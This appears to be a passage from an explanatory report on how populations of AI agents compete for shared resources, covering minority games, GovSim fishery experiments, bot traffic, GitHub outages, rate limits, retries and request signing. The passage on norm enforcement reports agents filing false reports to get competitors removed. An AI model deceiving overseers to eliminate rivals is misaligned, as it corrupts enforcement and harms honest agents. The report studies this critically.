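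Random numbers alone are not a dependable fix. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) gave them to 11 agents that scored points for being on the less popular of two sides, but few of the agents' choices followed the numbers. In the same small pilot, a single agent using a stronger model did slightly better than the others, but when six agents used that model, they did clearly worse than the rest. Paying for a better model may therefore not help once competitors have it too.

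Operators of ordinary software have had the same problem. According to *Stochastic Coordination in Heterogeneous Load Balancing Systems* (2021), programs that distribute jobs can all pick the same lightly loaded servers and overload them, which is why Netflix limits the queue information that such programs use. *Network Load Balancing Methods* (2017) describes a remedy for out-of-date queue lengths, in which the program adds each job it sends to the last known length of that server's queue. Independent agents cannot do this, because each knows only about its own requests. The publisher could do it for them by lowering the availability it shows as more agents read the page, but that would help only if the agents arrived one after another.

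A publisher could also replace the public message with private recommendations. *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) studies recommendations that no driver has a reason to disobey, like the coin toss for two aircraft and one runway. On the two roads, the publisher could send 25 agents to each. An agent that trusted the others to comply would expect to take 60 minutes by obeying and 61.6 by switching. The theory assumes that users act in their own interest, but agents that pass up a saving of 69 minutes don't always do so. If a service can turn requests away, it is safer to issue bookings and enforce them.

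Whatever a service publishes, its operator should test it on a population of the models that will read it, since one agent's sensible answer is little evidence of how fifty will behave together. The test should also cover formatting. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents moved around a circle after reading a description of the others' positions. GPT agents synchronized when they read a numerical summary but not when they read a histogram, and Claude agents did the reverse at the stronger of two settings. Given the stampede on day 31, introducing a message change in stages may also be safer, although nobody has tested this.

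### What two roads leave out

Real services rarely offer two identical options to users who all choose at the same moment. Agents arrive at different times, have different tasks, and can often see the current load before they commit. They may also be able to wait, which the road game did not allow. Any of these differences could spread agents across the options. Even with only two routes, the result depends on the set-up. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 language-model agents settled into a stable division within 20 days instead of swapping roads every morning.

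Other simplifications make congestion less harmful in the game than it can be on a shared server. In the game, everyone still gets to work on a crowded road, and travel time rises linearly with traffic. An overloaded server may reject requests or stop altogether, and the rejected agents may try again and add to the load. The game has no retries, so its results cannot show how an overload would grow or how long it would last.

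The road experiment also never mixed models in one population, though its figures allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that equal numbers of agents run on GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and that each model responds as it did alone. With the plain tip, about 35% of agents would choose the emptier road, and the average travel time would be at least 63.5 minutes, far better than Claude or Gemini achieved alone. With the warning, only 10% would choose it, and the average would be at least 85.6 minutes. Using several suppliers helps when their models tend to make different choices, but the warning led most agents on all three models to choose the same road.

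## Seven agents and a scarce resource: coordination without a coordinator

Unlike the commuters in the road game, many software agents can wait and try again later. But when nobody assigns turns or publishes a forecast they can react to, it is harder to predict whether enough of them will wait.

### The El Farol bar problem

The economist Brian Arthur posed this problem in 1994, using the example of a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Suppose 100 people want to go every Thursday. The evening is fun if no more than 60 come and unpleasant if more do. Everyone decides at the same time, without consulting the others, and knows only how many people came in past weeks.

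A forecast that everyone believes cannot be right, because everyone reacts to it in the same way. If a rule predicts 40 visitors, all 100 people go, and if it predicts 80, nobody goes. More data or a better rule would not help as long as everyone used the same rule.

But a mixture of rules can work. Suppose 40 people came last week. Those who expect similar attendance this week will go, while those who expect a swing to high attendance will stay home. If 60 people hold the first view and 40 the second, the bar is exactly full. Arthur gave each simulated person several rules of this kind. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains, when attendance falls below the threshold, more people's rules lead them to go, and when it rises above, fewer do. Attendance therefore averages near the threshold but swings widely from week to week.

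In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Players see which side won in recent rounds but not what the others are choosing now.

Suppose 11 players each gain or lose a point per round. At best, five win and six lose, for an average score of −0.09. If everyone chooses by coin toss, the average is −0.25. In the pilot by Chong and colleagues, groups consisting only of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents averaged −0.26, about the same as coin tosses. Groups of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged −0.40, because its copies tended to choose the same side.

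### Johnson's experiment

In March 2026 Johnson reported a similar game with seven agents and a resource that could serve between one and six of them at once. The agents ran on small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. In each round, an agent decided whether to try to use the resource in three steps:

1. Its model read the number of agents that had tried in recent rounds, as a string such as "3,1,2,4,", and gave a probability to each possible next number.
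2. A program outside the model added up the probabilities of all the numbers that would fit within the capacity. The total, f, was the forecast chance that there would be room.
3. The agent tried with probability p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f), where p was its "disposition", a number between 0 and 1.

An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. If the forecast chance of room is 10%, the p = 1 agent tries to use the resource 10% of the time and the p = 0 agent 90%. An agent with p = 0.5 tries half the time whatever the forecast. Agents score a point if they try and there is room, or if they hold back and the resource overloads. Otherwise they lose a point.

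Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. At levels 1 and 2 all the agents were identical, while at levels 3 to 5 they ran on six different models. Agents at levels 2, 4 and 5 could adjust their dispositions over time, and those at level 5 also formed tribes with others of similar disposition. Johnson calculated the results for the first two levels and simulated the other three, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity.

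When the capacity-to-population ratio was below about 0.5, level 1 produced the least overload and level 2 the most. Above 0.5, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overload. The crossover stayed near 0.5 in groups of 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that diversity and learning increase overload when a resource is scarce and reduce it when the resource is plentiful. On this view, a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should give the cars identical, cheap software, but if it had five charging points, it should invest in different models that learn.

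When the resource was scarce, at capacity 2, tribes reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points compared with level 4. The agents usually split into two opposing tribes of three, with one agent in neither, which limited how many tried to use the resource at the same time. With more capacity, the tribes made overload slightly worse.

### What the simplest agents knew

Johnson describes level 1 as a population of identical language models, but according to the paper's methods section, each agent is a weighted coin flip, with probability C/N (the capacity divided by the number of agents) of trying to use the resource. Average demand therefore equals capacity from the start. The agents at the higher levels never learn the capacity, although the program that calculates f uses it.

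For seven agents and a capacity of 2, each level 1 agent tries with probability 2/7. The chance that no more than two try is

(5/7)⁷ + 7 × (2/7) × (5/7)⁶ + 21 × (2/7)² × (5/7)⁵ = 0.095 + 0.266 + 0.319 = 0.679

so the resource overloads in about 32% of rounds. The table compares this population with seven agents that know nothing and toss a fair coin.

| Capacity | Overload if each tries with probability C/7 | Overload if each tosses a fair coin |
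|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The values in the two columns cross between capacities 3 and 4, as Johnson's curves do, although neither population in the table has any diversity, learning or tribes. At capacity 1, the coin-tossers overload the resource 94% of the time, compared with 91.5% for Johnson's level 5 agents.

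The likely reason is that Johnson's more sophisticated agents also tried to use the resource about half the time. Their dispositions started evenly spaced between 0 and 1. If all their models make the same forecast, the followers and anti-followers cancel out, and average demand is 3.5 whatever the capacity. Johnson notes that demand at level 5 stayed around three to four even when there was room for more. However sophisticated its agents are, such a population will usually overload a resource with two places but rarely one with six.

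Johnson is right that the capacity-to-population ratio matters and that a designer can know it in advance. But the experiment doesn't show that diversity is harmful under scarcity, because the agents that did best were the only ones with the ratio built in. Levels 2 and 4 both include learning, and level 4, which had different models, overloaded less, which suggests that diversity helps. For the city with two charging points, the more useful advice is to tell the cars how many charging points and cars there are.

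Even with that information, independent choice is a crude rule. If each of the seven agents tried with probability 1/7 instead of 2/7, overload at capacity 2 would fall from 32% to 6.5%, but on average only one agent would try for the two places. Overload rates don't measure this waste. At capacity 6, the coin-tossing agents almost never overload the resource, but they leave an average of 2.5 places empty.

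The individual success rates are also easy to misread, because an agent that holds back during an overload counts as a winner. At capacity 1, the followers at level 5 won 84.2% of their rounds, while the system overloaded in 91.5%. There was room in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least 75.7 of those 84.2 percentage points came from holding back. Johnson describes this as some individuals profiting while the group fails, but in most of these wins the agent did not use the resource, just as a car that avoids a queue at a charging point does not charge its battery.

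The models are also small and old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest model in the experiment has 410 million parameters. Johnson argues that small devices without a reliable internet connection will run models like these. But the models in the experiment only continued a string of digits. They had no description of the game and could not reason about what the other agents might do.

### Larger commercial models

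In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested commercial models on the same sort of game. The test was fairer because the agents received the rules, the capacity and the number of players. Groups had only three or four agents and played for 30 to 100 rounds.

If four agents share a resource with two places and each tries to use it at random half the time, they overload it in 31% of rounds. The models did worse than this even though they had the ratio of places to agents. Smaller models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded the resource in 54% of rounds, and larger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72.5%.

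The difference between large and small models is less certain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the personalities in the prompts and the method of adding randomness varied across their 43 runs, along with model size. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. With two places, an overload requires at least three of the four agents to try, so at 72.5% overload, the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper places 19 of the 20 agents from the large-model runs in a behavioural group that averages only 21%.

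The agents' assigned personality greatly affected how often they overloaded the resource. In groups of three with one place, agents told to be cautious overloaded it 25% of the time, almost the same as the 26% expected from C/N. Agents told to be optimistic did so 89% of the time. Mori and Johnson attribute high overload partly to agents that reason alike and move together, but their measure of correlation was low in these groups. Over-demand alone is enough to explain the result, because three independent agents that each try 80% of the time would overload one place in 90% of rounds.

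The scoring may have encouraged this. In a group of three with one place, the probability that earns the group the most points is 1/2, rather than the 1/3 that matches capacity, and it causes overload half the time. An operator that rewards agents for guessing correctly should not expect them to protect the resource as well. But the scoring does not explain the results for four agents and two places, where a probability of 1/2 both matches capacity and earns the most points.

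Communication may help agents keep attendance closer to capacity. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes agents that could talk to one another and move around near the bar. Mori and Johnson report that attendance among the 20 agents settled slightly above capacity.

### When overuse lasts

Crowding at the bar one week doesn't reduce the space available the next, but other resources take time to recover, so overuse in one round leaves less for later rounds. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that has since become a common test of whether language-model agents can preserve such a resource.

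In its best-known version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the lake starts full, the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons each. If each takes 12 tons, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents catch all the remaining fish in the third.

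Most of the 15 models tested in 2024 emptied the resource almost immediately. The best, GPT-4o, kept it from running out for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, averaged over the fishery and two similar scenarios. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a replication, largely reproduced these results.

The agents could talk after each harvest, and they usually used the conversation to agree on limits. When Piatti and colleagues removed these conversations for the four best models, overuse rose by 22%. But an outsider could undermine these agreements. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

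Adding a single sentence to the agents' memory also helped. It told them that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and it extended average survival by four months. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, asking what would happen if everybody did the same. However, the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, as Johnson's level 1 did, so they did not have to work it out. The experiment does not separate the effect of the moral reasoning from the effect of knowing the limit.

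The task is not hard for a program that can practise. In *Kant-Q* (2026), simple learning programs without a language model kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing for all 12 months. One version learned a single action for all agents, and each agent caught 120 tons, the most per agent the lake can sustain.

### Dividing the catch without talking

More recent work shows that language-model agents can also manage a shared resource without communicating if they have a way to divide it. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five copies of a Qwen3.5 model that could not talk to each other. With ordinary reasoning, the resource lasted an average of 27% of the 12 rounds. Asking each agent to predict the others' actions raised this only to 32%. An agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take its own share first.

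The third method raised the figure to 85%. Each agent had a public label, from A0 to A4, and was prompted to work out from the shared situation how the whole group should divide the resource, then take the part that matched its label. Because the agents reasoned alike, they tended to arrive at the same division.

A rota based on labels would solve Johnson's game. With seven numbered agents and two places, agents 1 and 2 could go first, then 3 and 4, and so on. The resource would never overload, and both places would always be full. But everyone would have to know the list of agents and follow the rota. An operator that could register extra agents or send its agent out of turn would gain by doing so.

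Without such a method, the outcome again depends largely on the ratio of demand to supply. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve that renews fastest when it is half full. The agents could not communicate and were instructed to keep their own electricity running. GPT, Gemini and Grok agents all preserved the reserve when their total demand was no higher than its fastest rate of renewal, but all three overdrew it when demand was 10% or 20% above that rate.

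At the higher level, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times the fastest renewal rate, so they asked for roughly what they needed and showed little restraint. Self-interest alone does not explain this, because the researchers calculated that the reserve would last if purely selfish users gave reasonable weight to their own future supply. The agents behaved more like users who cared too little about later rounds.

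### Laws and penalties

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write laws for the GovSim lake as short computer programs. A law that won a majority vote took effect automatically and could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each of the five agents needed seven units of fish a round to stay in the game. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and counted the runs that lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving.

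| Sustainable catch, compared with the 35 units needed | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units throughout | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5 units | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 units | 0% | 2.5% |

Agents could talk in both conditions, so communication alone did not save the lake once fish became scarce. Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the improvement was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons.

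In the harshest case, a catch of 28 units could feed only four agents. The agents often proposed expelling a member but rarely agreed to it. Across the three cases, laws whose preview named the member to be expelled passed 1.6% of the time. In a separate test, the same law won 8% of votes when the preview named who would be expelled and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Voters therefore need to see what an automatic rule could do later as well as what it would do today.

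Starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury was a less drastic solution. It raised success in the harshest case from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in ten of the 40 runs. The final shortage was seven units a round, so the treasury could have covered it for all 12 rounds. Most groups still failed, because they also had to protect the fish and pass a law to share out the treasury's units. Letting the models reason at length before acting also raised success to 27.5%, but every successful group had reduced its membership.

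Penalties create another opportunity for abuse. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report rule-breakers in a fishery, a social media market and a contest between chatbots. Half of each population behaved badly. Under the simplest rule, any report removed the accused agent at once. In the market and the contest, some bad agents filed false reports to remove competitors, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones.

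In the fishery, bad agents that had learned their behaviour from unrelated training data mostly filed accurate reports, because removing a greedy rival left more fish for them. Agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports. Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking each agent's reliability over time and increasing the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best system removed half as many good agents as the simplest rule did, while removing bad agents at the same rate. They scored the systems on these removals, so the scores don't show whether the fish stock lasted.

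Restraint may be harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write fixed strategies, some selfish and some for the common good, and then simulated users who copied whichever assistants earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low.

The rules of their shared-resource game suggest why. A selfish agent takes twice as much as a restrained one, whatever the size of the group. If one agent is selfish for a round, a full stock recovers to only 84% of capacity in a group of four, but to 99% in a group of 64. So in the larger group, neither the selfish agent nor the users who copy it will notice much damage until many others have done the same.

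## Websites and code hosting under agent traffic: rate limits, backoff and identity

A public website has the same weakness as a large fishery, in that one visitor's overuse does little noticeable harm. Websites also have no fixed list of users to divide their capacity among, because anyone can send a request under almost any name.

### How much of the traffic is AI

Estimates of bot traffic differ mainly because they count different things. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), an analysis of public data from Cloudflare, puts bots of all kinds at 35.5% of web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. Cloudflare runs a network that carries and filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web. In June, its chief executive gave a figure of 57.4%, but only for requests for web content (PPC Land, 2026). Bots presumably make up a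 larger share when images and scripts are excluded, because a person's browser may load dozens of them with a page, while a bot often takes only the text.

TechnologyChecker attributes about 34% of bot traffic in June to AI. If that share applies to all bots, AI made about 12% of all requests, close to the 13% that the device-detection company 51Degrees measured. Benjamin (2026) reports in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* that visits from AI harvesting bots rose by more than 60% in a year.

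Few of these bots are agents carrying out a task for someone. Nearly half of AI crawling in the third quarter collected training data, and only 3.7% responded to something a user did. These user-triggered requests grew more than 15-fold during 2025, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (2025). The count probably misses agents that operate an ordinary browser on the user's own computer. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold, but its figure of over 50% covers all non-human traffic.

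The number of requests is also a poor guide to the load they cause. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller reported in July 2025 that the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, was using 50% more bandwidth than in January 2024, largely because of bots. Bots made 35% of page views but 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic. Per page view, a bot therefore caused roughly 3.4 times as much of this traffic as a person, since (65/35) ÷ (35/65) = 3.4. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia caches around the world. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which the main data centres have to supply.

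Wikimedia can absorb a good deal of this, although it warned in an account reprinted in The Signpost (2025) that the higher baseline leaves less room for surges of human readers. Smaller sites have less spare capacity. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) describes many open-source projects as struggling. Drew DeVault, who founded the code host SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that fending off crawlers took between 20% and 100% of the working week.

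### What broke at GitHub

GitHub, the largest code host, gets more traffic from agents in the strict sense, because coding agents read code, run tests and submit changes there. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found signs of an agent in 32.5% of a sample of public pull requests (proposed changes to a project). In October 2025 GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it was designing for 30 times its current scale, and GitHub's *An update on GitHub availability* (2026) gives agents' share of software development as the main reason.

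On 17 August 2026 much of the site failed for 7 hours and 47 minutes. The sequence appears in GitHub's status report, which Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026) reproduces. Traffic reached a new peak, and a component in one data centre failed to expand because its scaling policy was watching the wrong limit. The load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, then ran out of capacity, and users could not log in. About 20% of web and API requests failed at the peak. (An API is the interface through which programs, rather than people, use a service.)

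Retries then prolonged the outage. Slow replies from one internal service triggered a bug in the code editor VS Code that made it keep retrying requests for the tokens that give access to GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot. Token requests rose from a normal 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Most services recovered in about three hours, but the token service took more than seven. Engineers had to block the requests and let them back in gradually.

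The evidence that agents caused this outage is indirect. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) attributes the outage to insufficient capacity and notes that monthly commits, or saved changes to code, had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. It does not identify who sent the peak traffic. The retry loop was an ordinary bug in an editor, and most of the nine incidents in GitHub's availability report for May 2026 had even more ordinary triggers. In one, a database table ran out of ID numbers, and in another, an automated review suspended an account that GitHub depended on.

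Growth can still make ordinary faults worse. On 6 August 2026, a routine software update briefly took some of GitHub's servers out of use. The remaining servers were so close to their limits that the failure spread across several clusters, according to GitHub's availability report for that month. Agents seem to have used up much of the spare capacity that would once have hidden such a fault.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

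A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which bots may visit which pages. Well-behaved crawlers read the file first and skip the pages closed to them, but the file is only a request and can't stop a crawler that ignores it.

Websites have increasingly used robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a study of the websites that supply major collections of training text. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of that text under such restrictions rose from almost none to more than 5%. For text from the most actively maintained sites, it rose to over a quarter.

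Compliance with robots.txt is uneven. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put different robots.txt files on their own servers and found that compliance varied by type of bot. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found only moderate compliance among AI bots and another that found the major AI crawlers generally comply. Both findings could be right, because some of the noncompliant traffic comes from other bots using a well-known crawler's name. Petrillo and Müller also saw crawlers ignore Wikimedia's robots.txt and evade its rate limits.

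Full compliance with robots.txt would not prevent overload, because the file mainly covers where a bot may go and has no generally accepted way to limit how fast. It may not apply to agents at all. Google's documentation, for example, distinguishes page fetches requested by a user from crawling, and such fetches generally ignore the file.

### Refusing and queueing

A rate limit caps the number of requests a client can make in a given time. One common method gives each client a bucket of tokens. With a limit of 500 requests an hour, the bucket gains a token every 7.2 seconds, and each request uses one. A client with 20 saved tokens can send 20 requests at once, but then must wait 7.2 seconds for each further one. When the bucket is empty, the server replies with code 429, "Too Many Requests", often with a Retry-After header that gives the number of seconds to wait.

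Wikimedia introduced rate limits across all its APIs in 2026. MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* (2026) lists hourly limits of 500 requests for a client identified only by its IP address, 1,000 for a logged-out browser, and 10,000 for a logged-in bot. Bots that a wiki's community has approved get higher limits. Wikimedia wants to persuade clients to identify themselves, since about a third of API requests came from unidentified clients.

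A fixed limit for each client does not limit the total. If 100,000 clients all stay within 500 requests an hour, the service can still receive 50 million an hour, or nearly 14,000 a second. When traffic is light, the same limit blocks requests that the servers could easily handle.

Rate limits can also go wrong in operation. On 5 August, GitHub applied a protective limit more broadly than it intended and delayed every new job for its Copilot cloud agent for 52 minutes, according to GitHub's *Some Copilot Cloud Agent jobs not starting* (2026). In May, GitHub's own systems hit an internal limit while creating virtual machines. Their backoff code did not recognise the response code they received, so it never started.

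A server can hold a request in a queue instead of refusing it. This smooths out short bursts, but a long queue can waste capacity. If 10,000 requests are waiting and the server answers 100 a second, a new request waits 100 seconds. If the client gives up after 30 seconds and sends the request again, the old one stays in the queue, and the server eventually processes it even though nobody is waiting for the answer. Something similar happened during GitHub's outage on 6 August, when machines picked up jobs that GitHub had already revoked and got stuck retrying them while valid work piled up. Keeping the queue short and clearly refusing further requests when it is full is usually safer.

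### How senders share a link

Retries were already a problem on computer networks in October 1986, when the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, California, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Data travels in packets, and a sender that gets no acknowledgement for a packet sends it again. On the congested network many acknowledgements were only late, so senders filled it with second copies of packets that had already arrived or were still in a queue, and almost no new data got through.

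Van Jacobson, who investigated the collapse, published a remedy in 1988 that became part of TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. Each sender limits its window, w, which is the number of packets it can have unacknowledged at one time, and adjusts it as follows:

no packet lost in a round trip: w becomes w + 1

packet lost: w becomes w ÷ 2

This method is called additive increase, multiplicative decrease. No central body decides how much each sender may use, and the senders don't need to know how many others there are.

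The rule also moves senders towards equal shares. Suppose a link can carry 100 packets per round trip, and sender A starts with a window of 80 packets and sender B with 20. Both add one packet per round trip until the total exceeds 100, then both lose a packet and halve their windows.

| | Sender A | Sender B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| After the first halving | 40.5 | 10.5 | 30 |
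| After the second | 32.8 | 17.8 | 15 |
| After the third | 28.9 | 21.4 | 7.5 |

Adding one to each window leaves the gap between them unchanged, and halving both windows halves the gap. If the senders instead raised their windows by the same percentage, A's window would always be four times the size of B's.

The example assumes that both senders have the same round-trip time, notice losses together and follow the rule. A sender that never halves its window takes the bandwidth the others give up. A sender that opens ten connections against a rival's one gets about ten elevenths of the link, even if every connection follows the rule. TCP has worked despite this largely because most people use the version that came with their operating system and never change it.

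Agents could treat a 429 reply like a lost packet, halving their request rate after each refusal and raising it slowly after successes. If the few most popular software libraries for agents did this by default, most agents would probably comply automatically. But agents can also write their own code, as the ones in Anthropic's job queue did when they settled on 30 requests a second.

### A thousand clients try again

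Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second, and a brief fault cuts off 1,000 clients at once. The service recovers immediately and refuses any requests above its capacity. How long the clients wait then depends on how they retry.

If 1,000 refused clients each wait ten seconds between attempts, they all return together at ten seconds. The service can handle 100 requests per second, so it answers 100 clients and refuses 900, which return at 20 seconds, and so on. The last clients succeed after 100 seconds. The clients send 1,000 + 900 + … + 100 = 5,500 retries, and the service is idle for nine seconds out of every ten.

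With exponential backoff, the wait doubles after every failure, from one second to two, four, eight and so on. Used alone, this makes matters worse, because the clients still all retry at the same time, only at longer intervals. They again need ten attempts, and the last one comes after 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

A random delay, which engineers call jitter, spreads out requests that would otherwise arrive together. Suppose 1,000 clients each send a request to a server that can handle 100 a second. Each client picks a random moment within the first second, and those that fail pick one within the next two seconds, then the next four, then the next eight. In the first second, 1,000 requests arrive and 100 succeed. In the next two seconds, 900 arrive and 200 succeed. Then 700 arrive over four seconds and 400 succeed. The last 300 arrive over eight seconds, at fewer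 than 40 a second, and all succeed.

| Retry rule | Requests sent | Time until all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait ten seconds each time | 5,500 | 100 s |
| Double the wait each time | 5,500 | 1,023 s |
| Random moment in windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 s | 2,900 | Under 15 s |
| Random moment in one 20 s window | 1,000 | Under 20 s |

The method in the last row produces the fewest requests, but it requires knowing that 1,000 clients are waiting and that the service can answer 100 a second. As in Johnson's game, knowing the ratio of capacity to population avoids much trial and error. The service is best placed to know this ratio, and could use it to give each client a different Retry-After time. If it tells all of them to wait 60 seconds, they will return together. MediaWiki advises clients that receive no Retry-After time to wait at least five seconds or use exponential backoff. It does not mention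 random delay, which matters more than doubling the wait in this example.

Doubling the delay between retries is still useful when the length of an outage is unknown, because it keeps clients from sending frequent requests to a service that is still down. According to a copy of its robot policy, the Wikimedia Foundation goes further for some of its developer sites, asking crawlers to send one request at a time, at least a second apart, and to stop for at least 15 minutes after a server error.

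All of this depends on clients not cheating. In the first second of the example, a client that sends one request has about a 10% chance of success. If one client sends 30 requests while the other 999 send one each, and the service picks 100 requests at random, that client's chance rises to about 95%. If all 1,000 clients send 30, no client's chance is better than 10%, and the service has 30,000 requests to sort through.

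Retries also multiply as they pass through layers of software. If an app, a gateway and an internal service each try three times before giving up, one click can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. A retry budget prevents this by limiting retries to, say, a tenth of normal traffic. With such a budget, 8,000 requests a second could grow only to 8,800, whereas GitHub's token requests grew about tenfold. After the August outage, GitHub said it was introducing retry limits, retry budgets and varied timeouts between its services. Retries had already caused problems a year earlier, when they first hid a fault in GitHub's search system and then overwhelmed the load balancers, according to its availability report for August 2025.

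### One operator, many identities

A limit on each client fails if one operator can pose as many clients, a tactic security researchers call a Sybil attack. Under Wikimedia's rules, an operator with 20 internet addresses can make as many requests anonymously as one logged-in bot can, and an operator with 2,000 addresses can make a million an hour. DeVault described crawlers that used tens of thousands of addresses, mostly belonging to home connections. Each address sent no more than one request in any period SourceHut measured, so no per-address limit would catch them.

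Such traffic can also pass for human. heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human* reports that Wikimedia counted some visits as human before discovering that they came from bots built to evade detection. Wikimedia's estimates of bot traffic are therefore probably too low.

One defence is to base limits on the work requested instead of on who requests it. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly publications, changed its limits in July 2026 to depend on the type of request, because a few users were making large numbers of complex requests from several addresses (Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026)). A site could go further and set a single cap for all anonymous searches combined. This would protect the server whatever names the clients used, but it would not protect honest visitors, because an operator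 controlling 900 of the 1,000 addresses sharing the cap would get about 90% of the searches.

### Making each request cost something

Charging for each request removes the incentive to pose as many users. At a tenth of a cent per page, a million pages cost $1,000 whether the requests come from one identity or 10,000.

Websites can require visitors to spend computing time. Anubis, a program that many open-source projects adopted in 2025, makes each new visitor's browser find a number that, when combined with text from the server, produces a scrambled code (a hash) beginning with a set number of zeros. There is no known shortcut, so the browser has to guess. Each digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so finding a hash that begins with d zeros takes 16ᵈ guesses on average. The server can check the answer with one calculation.

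With five zeros, a puzzle takes about a million guesses, or roughly a second on a computer that makes a million a second. A crawler that solved a new puzzle for each of a million pages would need about 290 hours of processor time, which would cost about $15 at five cents an hour. An old phone might be five times slower and take five seconds, so a puzzle hard enough to deter a well-funded crawler would drive people away first. A solved puzzle usually gives access to many pages, which lowers the crawler's cost further. These puzzles mostly stop simple bots that cannot run a browser's code.

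Sites can instead charge crawlers for access. In July 2025 Cloudflare introduced a system that lets a site answer a crawler with code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site. *terms.txt* argues that robots.txt only states a preference and cannot serve as a licence, and proposes a separate protocol for consent and payment.

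So far, these schemes aim mainly to pay publishers for content. A price that doesn't vary by time of day gives crawlers no reason to avoid busy hours. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but concede that licensing is unlikely to fully replace the income publishers have lost. Wikimedia's approach does more to reduce load. Its content is free, but it sells high-volume users a separate service, which moves them off the servers that readers use.

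No charge works on a crawler that passes for a person, unless people pay as well.

### Signed requests

A bot usually identifies itself with a line of text that anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth, a scheme developed through the internet's main standards body, replaces this with a signature. The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys and publishes one on its website. The agent signs each request with the other key, which stays secret. The signature covers the name of the site the agent is visiting and an expiry time. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature. An impostor without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature, and a copied one soon expires.

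A site can then give each known operator its own rate limit, lower that limit if the operator ignores refusals, and complain to the operator when its agents cause problems. ASTM's drone standard similarly uses a record of past conformance. But a signature only establishes who sent a request, and a badly behaved operator can sign its requests too. It could also register 100 domain names for perhaps $1,000 a year and sign with a different key for each. To guard against this, sites can give new domains a small allowance and raise it as their operators behave well, or require an identity that is harder to multiply, such as a registered company.

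The main weakness is that signing is voluntary. Bots have little reason to sign if a site gives unsigned visitors generous access. But people's browsers don't sign either, so a site that restricts unsigned visitors too tightly also shuts out human readers.

### Who decides which agents get in

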